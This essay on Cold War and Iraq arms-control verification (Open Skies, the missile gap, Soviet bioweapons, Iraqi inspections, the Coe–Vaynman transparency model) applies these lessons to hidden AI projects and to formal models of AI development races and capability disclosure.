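Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave his answer at the buffet that evening. It was "100 percent negative", according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). He said the exchange would do nothing for disarmament or security, and would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the idea "spying", according to a later account in *Time*.

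The objection had some force, because equal rights of inspection would not have produced equal gains. A Soviet diplomat could learn much about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, describes how the Soviet Union closed most of its territory to Westerners and punished citizens who spoke to them. Open Skies would therefore have given American planners much more new information, including where to aim their bombers. Baruch's proposed survey of Soviet mines and plants had raised the same problem nine years earlier.

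The United States offered in October to extend the flights to other countries, which would have exposed its own overseas bases. According to a chronology archived by ICAAD, an advocacy group, the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 for further work on Open Skies and a Soviet plan for ground inspection. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, refused again in February 1956. That summer the United States began photographing the Soviet Union without permission, using the U-2, an aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach.

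### Why the Americans expected hundreds of missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Khrushchev declared that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper accepted this claim as fact a few months later, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the agency.

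The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts could detect test flights but did not know about this decision, and they assumed that a missile still in testing would be widely deployed.

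A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to complete 30 to 40 missile tests by the middle of 1959, but when it met that August it had counted only 25. It concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, though it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be ready by late 1962.

CIA officers also asked American contractors what a large missile force requires. They estimated that the forecast Soviet programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but found no sign of them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range in Kazakhstan. The Air Force replied that the evidence must be in the large areas the U-2 had not photographed. Bird and Bird call this the problem of proving a negative, since only pictures of every possible site could show that the missiles did not exist.

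Institutional interests made agreement harder. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat and gave the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Opposition senators, including John F. Kennedy, used leaked figures against Eisenhower. When Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense said in January 1960 that there was no gap, he explained that analysts now estimated what Soviet leaders intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators wanted to know why the method had changed. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, tried to explain in private, but even there he would not discuss some of his sources. American secrecy helped the fear persist, because officials could not publish reassuring photographs without admitting to the reconnaissance flights.

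Eisenhower had suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly in the hope of an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile complexes. Khrushchev denounced the flight as espionage in *Summit Conference Statement* (1960), and the Paris summit collapsed. Time's *High Cards* reported that Eisenhower had intended to offer the aircraft to the United Nations at the summit, for inspection flights open to all.

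The fear led to costly weapons programmes. According to Bird and Bird, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after 1957. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gives more weight to the impression that Soviet rocket successes had made on everyone.

### What the satellites showed

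CORONA, a secret satellite that returned its film to Earth in a capsule, first worked properly in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. That mission yielded more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though its photographs were much less sharp. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax. Photographs taken that summer supported his claim, which was not enough on its own. They also showed that launch sites in the field closely resembled the ones at the test range, so analysts knew what to look for.

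On 21 September the intelligence agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers able to reach the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares this estimate with earlier forecasts, taken mostly from Parkinson and Potter, and with the number of launchers that later analysis established. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

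| Date and source of forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, joint estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
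| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The joint forecast of February 1960 for the middle of 1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. The September estimate was still too high for the current number, but its forecast for 1963 was right. Analysts could now count complexes under construction. Each took about a year and a half or longer to finish, so analysts had a fair idea of what would be ready two years later.

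The photographs gave good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the Air Force still dissented. They also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of targets in Europe, so America's allies had no reason to feel safer.

The evidence that observation ended the fear is stronger than the evidence that it reduced the number of American weapons. Bird and Bird write that the new estimate gave officials a basis for revising their weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's Deputy Secretary of Defense, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the Air Force at first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, then came down to 2,000, and that the administration settled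 on 1,000. He did not credit the satellites with this, but a request for thousands would have been harder to refuse if Congress had still believed in the gap. Even so, 1,000 was about eleven times the number of Soviet launchers in 1963.

Knowing that a rival is weak can also tempt a state to attack. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 National Security Council meeting, and reported that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected American missile superiority to be great enough in late 1963 for a successful first strike. No such attack followed, but a Soviet leader who suspected this kind of thinking would have had good reason to hide how few missiles he had, whatever he hoped to gain by boasting.

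### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

The public learned in stages that the gap did not exist. Gilpatric said in another interview, with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, that he and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. McNamara told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the United States was behind. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main finding in *The Washington Post*.

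Gilpatric made it official on 21 October, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, that Kennedy had read and approved. In the text carried by Realtime1960s, he said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Kremlin boasts. According to the excerpts in Time, he said the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Gilpatric later said he had wanted to convince Khrushchev, who was then threatening Western access to Berlin, that America would meet any threat there. He also wanted NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces, and found that the speech made his talks with British, Italian and West German ministers easier.

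In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install medium-range missiles in Cuba, and some historians hold that the Hot Springs speech helped to prompt this. The timing and the military logic both fit this view. Khrushchev settled on the plan in the spring, about seven months after the speech. His bluff had failed in public, and American analysts did not expect his better ICBMs to be ready until the second half of 1962, but he had plenty of medium-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba.

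But Khrushchev already knew what Gilpatric said about Soviet forces. The shortage of ICBMs gave him a reason to put missiles in Cuba whether or not American officials mentioned it, and Alsop's column had already revealed that the Americans knew. Khrushchev also had other motives. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was placing its own missiles in Turkey. In his memoirs he gave the defence of Cuba as his main reason, although he added that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. Gilpatric said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had regarded them as an important tactical step that complicated matters in NATO and Berlin, but not as a major strategic move.

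The speech probably made an existing problem more urgent for Khrushchev, but nobody can show that he would have left Cuba alone without it. If it did contribute, the harm came from the announcement, not the satellites. Washington could have warned Khrushchev privately about Berlin and spared him the public humiliation, but that would have done less to persuade the allies, who also needed to know that the missile gap did not exist.

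### The 1972 agreements

The Soviet Union soon had reconnaissance satellites too, so it had less reason to object to American ones. American Heritage observes that both governments came to accept Eisenhower's proposal in practice without signing it. They put part of it in writing in May 1972, in a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each side would check compliance by "national technical means", such as satellites, radars and other equipment under its own control. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or impede verification by deliberate concealment.

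Satellite reconnaissance was much easier for Moscow to accept than Bohr's open world. Satellites could photograph missile silos without exposing Soviet citizens to foreigners or foreign newspapers, so they posed little threat to the party's rule.

Satellite reconnaissance worked because silos are large, immobile and slow to build. According to *CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book* (1970), American satellites found 215 new Soviet ICBM silos in one year, 169 of them with CORONA. But satellites could not detect plans that nobody had yet acted on. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. An American estimate reposted by The Black Vault put the Soviet force at 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972.

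The negotiators chose a limit that satellites could verify. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellite cameras could not see, and both countries kept adding warheads.

Algorithms are even harder to count. A new training method may be a few pages of code, and researchers can copy it to another site without building anything. Soviet missile tests crossed thousands of kilometres within range of American radar, but a company can test an AI model inside a building. Satellite pictures of data centres would therefore be a poor guide for a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project. An agreement that counted only data centres and chips would have the same weakness as the limit on launchers, since a developer could comply while using better algorithms to get far more out of each chip.

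## Hidden weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq

Satellites could count missile silos, but from above, a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. In April 1972, a month before they agreed to check missile limits by satellite, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it had no inspectors. In written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) recounts that a British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, and that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both.

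### The programme behind the treaty

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks soon afterwards. But at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, which dated from 1928.

The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 facilities. Some belonged to the Ministry of Defence and others to the ministries of Agriculture and Health, or to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. About 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff took part, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the history Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed near.

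American deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme. After 1969, US agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought such stories might have greatly expanded Soviet work on anthrax. In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the stories did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers available to him never mention the stories, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, but that did not prove there wasn't one.

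### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news emerged. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany printed a brief report that October. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. They had not known what to look for until the émigrés reported the outbreak.

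Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This could have been true, because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. Much of it was second-hand, and he doubted it. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called yellow rain in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators eventually found unsubstantiated. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

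He could not visit the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. His team saw autopsy slides showing that victims had inhaled the spores, and then mapped where they had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had been in a narrow zone running downwind from the military facility. The former Biopreparat official Kanatjan Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers at the facility had forgotten to replace a filter.

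Even then the accident did not quite prove a violation. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from the defensive research the treaty allowed. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped, and Alibekov said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Outsiders can learn from an accident where to look, but they may still need an insider to explain what they have found.

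### Defectors and Yeltsin's admission

The first defector to reveal the Soviet programme was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibekov defected in 1992 and supplied more information.

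The American and British governments believed Pasechnik but could do little except complain. They asked Moscow to end the programme in March 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when their officials raised the matter. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. He was losing control of the country, and his military officials habitually lied to him. Western leaders also needed him for agreements on arms and German reunification, which probably limited how hard they pushed.

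Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were right, and in May he said so publicly. He promised to close the programme but left the officials who ran it in their posts, and more defectors reported that the work was continuing. That September Russia signed a Trilateral Statement with the United States and Britain, in which it promised access to its military biological facilities. The three countries exchanged some visits to non-military sites, but Russian negotiators stalled over the military ones from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996.

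Western money for converting the civilian plants bought access to them. Although an accident and several defectors had exposed the weapons programme when the treaty could not, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and he thought there was no way of knowing whether they still worked on weapons.

### What the inspectors in Iraq did not see

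Iraq did have inspectors. It had belonged since 1969 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year, but saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, which covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA (1992). The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the agency checked declared facilities for undeclared production, but did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in a country.

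In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor complex at Tuwaitha that was under IAEA safeguards, and the attack helped to drive Iraq's weapons work into secrecy. According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), which uses records captured after the 2003 invasion, Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, responded by giving the nuclear programme more resources and telling his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence services. Avoiding that help ruled out some technical routes, but it kept the rest hidden so well that Israel heard of the secret uranium enrichment only in 1989. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb within six months, but the American-led war to free Kuwait interrupted it. Two scholars whom Pauly cites think Iraq would otherwise probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s.

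The UN Security Council then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave inspectors much wider powers. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the IAEA, described the agency's earlier role as that of "a beat cop with a blindfold". In the summer of 1991 satellite images led inspectors to an army barracks, where Iraqi officials obstructed them. After a confrontation, Iraq admitted to several enrichment programmes but called them peaceful. According to FAS, it denied working on nuclear weapons until mid-October, when it conceded that it had built a site called Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

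Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's member states affirmed that the agency should verify the absence of undeclared nuclear material anywhere in a country. PNNL, an American national laboratory, notes that the agency could adopt some of the necessary measures under existing agreements but needed a new legal instrument for others, which became the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more of its nuclear activity, from uranium mines to related research and manufacturing, and lets inspectors into places beyond its declared facilities at short notice. Inspectors can then check whether a country's nuclear activities make sense as a whole, not only whether the accounts at each declared site balance. Inspectors in Iraq could have used these powers to ask to see the rest of Tuwaitha. But the protocol is voluntary, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional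 Protocol Adopted* points out, so a government planning a secret programme can decline it and accept the suspicion that follows.

### Disarmament that nobody believed

In 1991, while inspectors were uncovering Iraq's old programmes, Saddam ordered his officials to secretly destroy the remaining weapons and the evidence that they had existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programmes, advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew. Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, feared that a fuller admission would give the United States a pretext to attack. But according to the Arms Control Association, the UN had placed the burden of proof on Iraq and tied the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament. Iraq therefore needed the records it had destroyed to show that it had complied.

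In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they admitted everything he might know. They packed documents, computer disks and photographs into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on a farm Kamil owned, and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged this "a genuine attempt to come clean". But the boxes showed more extensive work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected, and Western analysts concluded at the time that a regime able to hide so much was probably hiding more. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), each new revelation made the lifting of sanctions less likely, and so did continued denial.

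Secret disarmament does not have to end this way. South Africa dismantled seven nuclear devices in secret by 1991 and announced it in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm research institute. But South Africa volunteered the information, while Iraq usually admitted to its activities after others had discovered them.

Saddam came to believe that nothing he did would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections. Outsiders then had to guess at the state of its weapons programmes. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, a pre-war article, treated seven years of Iraqi tricks as "all aimed at protecting" those programmes. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, cited the IAEA's failure before 1990 as a reason to distrust new inspections. MERIP's *A Case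 for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), by contrast, argued that inspections had worked well enough to contain Iraq's weapons.

Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he no longer had a weapons programme. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, played the UN recordings of intercepted Iraqi orders to clean a site before an inspection. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) explains that the Iraqis were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before. The United States invaded the following month and found no weapons.

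The ambiguity about Saddam's capabilities came from earlier lies and missing records. Many people still believe he maintained it on purpose to deter Iran, but Helfont finds no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and the Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later took it back. Saddam told his own officials in the late 1990s, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He felt that the United States must know this, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). It is harder to say how much the ambiguity contributed to the war, since some American officials may have cited the weapons to justify an invasion they wanted for other reasons.

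### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a further reason for Iraq's obstruction and a formal account of the trade-off that had already complicated the Baruch Plan and Open Skies. They ask why rivals so rarely agree not to arm, when arming is expensive and both would often gain from an agreement. They argue that something other than the usual explanation, fear of cheating, must prevent agreement, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

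In their model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond by attacking or by arming too. Under a deal, A makes concessions and B refrains from arming. If B cheats, it pays a cost $k$ in each period and obtains the weapon with probability $\lambda$. If the attempt does not succeed, A detects it with probability $\tau$. B will keep the deal if

$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda(W_n^B - V_p^B) - k$$

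$S$ is what the deal saves both sides compared with its collapse, and so the most A can offer as a reward. $W_n^B$ is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, $V_p^B$ is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because A detects it or because the weapon appears. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating, minus the cost. A more decisive weapon, or one B can build faster, makes cheating more tempting, so A needs a higher $\tau$. Spies or satellites are sometimes enough, as they were for the battleships limited by treaty in the 1920s and for missile silos in 1972.

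When they are not enough, B can raise $\tau$ by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where B is weak, which raises $W_o^A(\tau)$, the value to A of a conflict fought with that knowledge. A deal must therefore meet a second condition:

$$1 + \delta W_o^A(\tau) - k + \delta[\lambda W_n^B + (1-\lambda)V_c^B] \le \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

The right side is everything the two states have to share, now and in the future. The left side is the sum of what each could get by breaking the deal, A by attacking and B by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. (The 1 is the value of the current period, and $V_c^B$ is what B gets if its arming fails.) If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

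A deal is possible only if the minimum level of openness set by the first condition does not exceed the maximum set by the second. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The minimum is high for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and the maximum is low where a state keeps other secrets at the same sites, as closed and militarised states tend to do.

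In Iraq, inspectors needed far more access than Saddam could safely allow. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him from coups. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security.

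### How well it explains the two cases

This explains where inspectors met resistance better than the theory that Iraq had weapons to protect. But Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspection and there would have been no war, and that is hard to believe. Pauly finds that fear for the regime's survival explains Iraqi behaviour mainly in the later 1990s, especially after 1998. Before that, officials hid past work because they expected punishment for admitting it. The claim also depends on A rewarding compliance. In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, so Saddam would have had little to gain from admitting inspectors even if they posed no threat to him.

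In the model, A also never mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman say a modest error rate would not change their results. In Iraq, though, American analysts thought the regime was so good at hiding weapons that they expected to find no direct evidence of them. Under that assumption, more inspections could hardly have reassured them.

The Soviet case fits the model in a different way. Verifying a ban on biological weapons would have meant entering laboratories, factories and military bases across a closed country, so the model predicts that no workable deal would exist. Governments signed a ban anyway, and the Soviet Union broke it, as the first condition predicts when $\tau$ is low. The trade-off explains the closed laboratories of the 1990s less convincingly. Russian officers may have had legitimate secrets there, but the officials who had run the illegal programme were still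 in charge and had their own conduct to hide.

Russia and Iraq both kept inspectors out of sensitive sites, although Russia had violations to conceal and Iraq, by the late 1990s, had no banned weapons. Outsiders therefore learn little from a refusal if the regime would refuse whether or not it was cheating.

### What this implies for a secret AI project

A hidden AI project would look more like Biopreparat than like a missile force. The same staff and computers could serve a commercial product and a plan to dominate other states, and a government could place the project in a nominally private company. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the dilemma that states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. If all large AI training were banned, inspectors would not have to distinguish civilian from military uses. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar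 ban on all motor vehicles in the 1920s and 1930s, and note that it would fail if the civilian loss was too great.

Defectors from a secret AI project would probably come too late. Nearly eighteen years passed between the Central Committee's decision and Pasechnik's arrival in Britain, and advanced AI could change the balance of power much faster than that. Fewer people could defect, too. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff, and according to a National Defense University paper, Biopreparat scientists picked up military secrets from colleagues at work and in relaxed conversation. An AI project might need only the few hundred or few thousand people Tom Davidson described to Gultasli, and replacing researchers with obedient AIs would leave fewer people who might talk. Whistleblower laws offer no protection under such a regime, but foreign governments could offer asylum and a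 safe way to make contact. They would need to arrange both before a crisis.

Iraq's case is more relevant to inspection. Officials who saw only the data centres a government had declared could miss others, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991. To find undeclared sites, they would also need to trace chips and electricity. Bombing a declared site might lead the regime to hide the next one, as the bombing of Osirak did. If the same computers trained advanced models and ran the surveillance of the population, a ruler who had stopped the training might still keep inspectors out to protect his hold on power.

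One way to protect secrets during inspections is to show inspectors less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied partly on a sensor at a single factory, which showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate could serve the same purpose for AI, but only if no intelligence service used it for spying, as the CIA used UNSCOM.

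A regime that gave up a dangerous model would find it even harder to prove than Iraq found it to prove that it had given up its weapons. Deleting the model's weights in front of witnesses would not show that nobody had kept a copy. Complete training records would help, so the regime should preserve them from the beginning. Its rivals would have to say in advance what they would give in return for seeing the records. If they withheld that reward, as the United States withheld sanctions relief from Iraq, the next regime would have less reason to disclose its own programme.

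## What models of technology races say about revealing capabilities

Coe and Vaynman model rivals who might agree not to arm. Other theorists have modeled rivals who have no agreement and are racing to be the first to build a powerful and dangerous technology. A competitor in such a race can usually go faster by taking fewer precautions. How many it takes depends partly on what it knows about the others, so these models are useful for judging whether an AI developer should reveal how capable its systems are.

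### How a known lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $x$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $x - s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the enmity between the teams. When $\eta$ is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

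Suppose there are two teams and both know that one is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s_L$, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below $s_L - \Delta$, which would be worth about $s_L - \Delta$ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-\eta)s_L$. The leader is therefore secure only if

$$s_L - \Delta \le (1-\eta)s_L$$

which simplifies to $s_L \le \Delta/\eta$. Going lower would gain the leader nothing, because it already wins, and would make its own AI more dangerous. So it chooses

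$$s_L = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With an enmity of 0.6, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only about 0.17, so the risk is about 83 per cent. The leader can be completely safe once its lead reaches 0.6.

A leader with a lead of 0.3 cannot simply be more careful, because its rival would then do better by taking enough risk to win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the rival could win with a level just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the rival, compared with 0.32 for losing. When the leader chooses 0.5, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is already worth 0.2. The risk also depends on enmity. If the teams in this example reduced their enmity from 0.6 to 0.4, the risk would fall from 50 to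 25 per cent.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this race with two others in which the teams know less. In all three, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. When $\mu$ is large, capability affects the outcome more than cutting precautions does.

When teams do not know even their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. If one of $n$ teams cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $\eta s$. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/n$, because it has a one in $n$ chance of winning. The two effects balance when $s = \mu/(\eta n)$, again capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this degree of ignorance was close to the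 state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks and the strong ones can afford to be careful. With two teams, each chooses $s = x/(1+\eta)$, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of capability ($\mu$) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
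|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more the teams know, but this does not always follow from its formulas. A developer that already knows its own capability has to choose between the last two columns. At an enmity of 0.6, disclosure lowers the risk when $\mu$ is 1 but doubles it when $\mu$ is 3. Disclosure starts to increase the risk at a $\mu$ of about 1.6.

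Disclosure can do harm because two strong teams will take large risks if they learn that they are close in capability. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take such risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Two teams are much more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the chance that both teams fall below 1 is 1 per cent, but the chance that they are within 1 of each other is 19 per cent.

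A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that a laboratory can change its level of safety over time. Its leaders might spend much more on precautions if they came to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe. This objection is serious because everyone in the model knows from the start exactly how dangerous the technology is. Teams may therefore become more competitive when they learn of progress, but they never become more careful out of fear.

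### Races that luck can decide

The team with the highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. But research is partly a matter of luck, and a weaker group sometimes makes a discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give both states a chance of winning. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state $i$ beats state $j$ is

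$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i) + \exp(mk_j)}$$

The parameter $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. When $m$ is 0, both states are equally likely to win. With an advantage of 0.3 in $k$, a state wins 57 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if $m$ is 10. As $m$ grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the leader's safety is $\Delta/\eta$, as in the earlier model.

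They compare the same three conditions, which they call unknown, private and public information. They treat the first as a lower bound, since real states have at least some idea of their own abilities. Their example of private information is the Soviet biological programme, which operated in closed cities left off most maps. Capabilities may become public because a state demonstrates them or because rivals spy too well for anyone to keep them secret.

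In this model, making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the weaker one sees that cutting safety will not help it, but they cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on $m$. For two evenly matched states, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by about $m/4$ times the size of the cut. A cut of 0.1 therefore adds about 15 percentage points when $m$ is 6, but only 2.5 when $m$ is 1. When $m$ is low, luck decides most of the outcome, so a close rival gives a state little reason to be reckless. When capabilities are private, safety improves more slowly as $m$ falls, and weak states keep taking risks.

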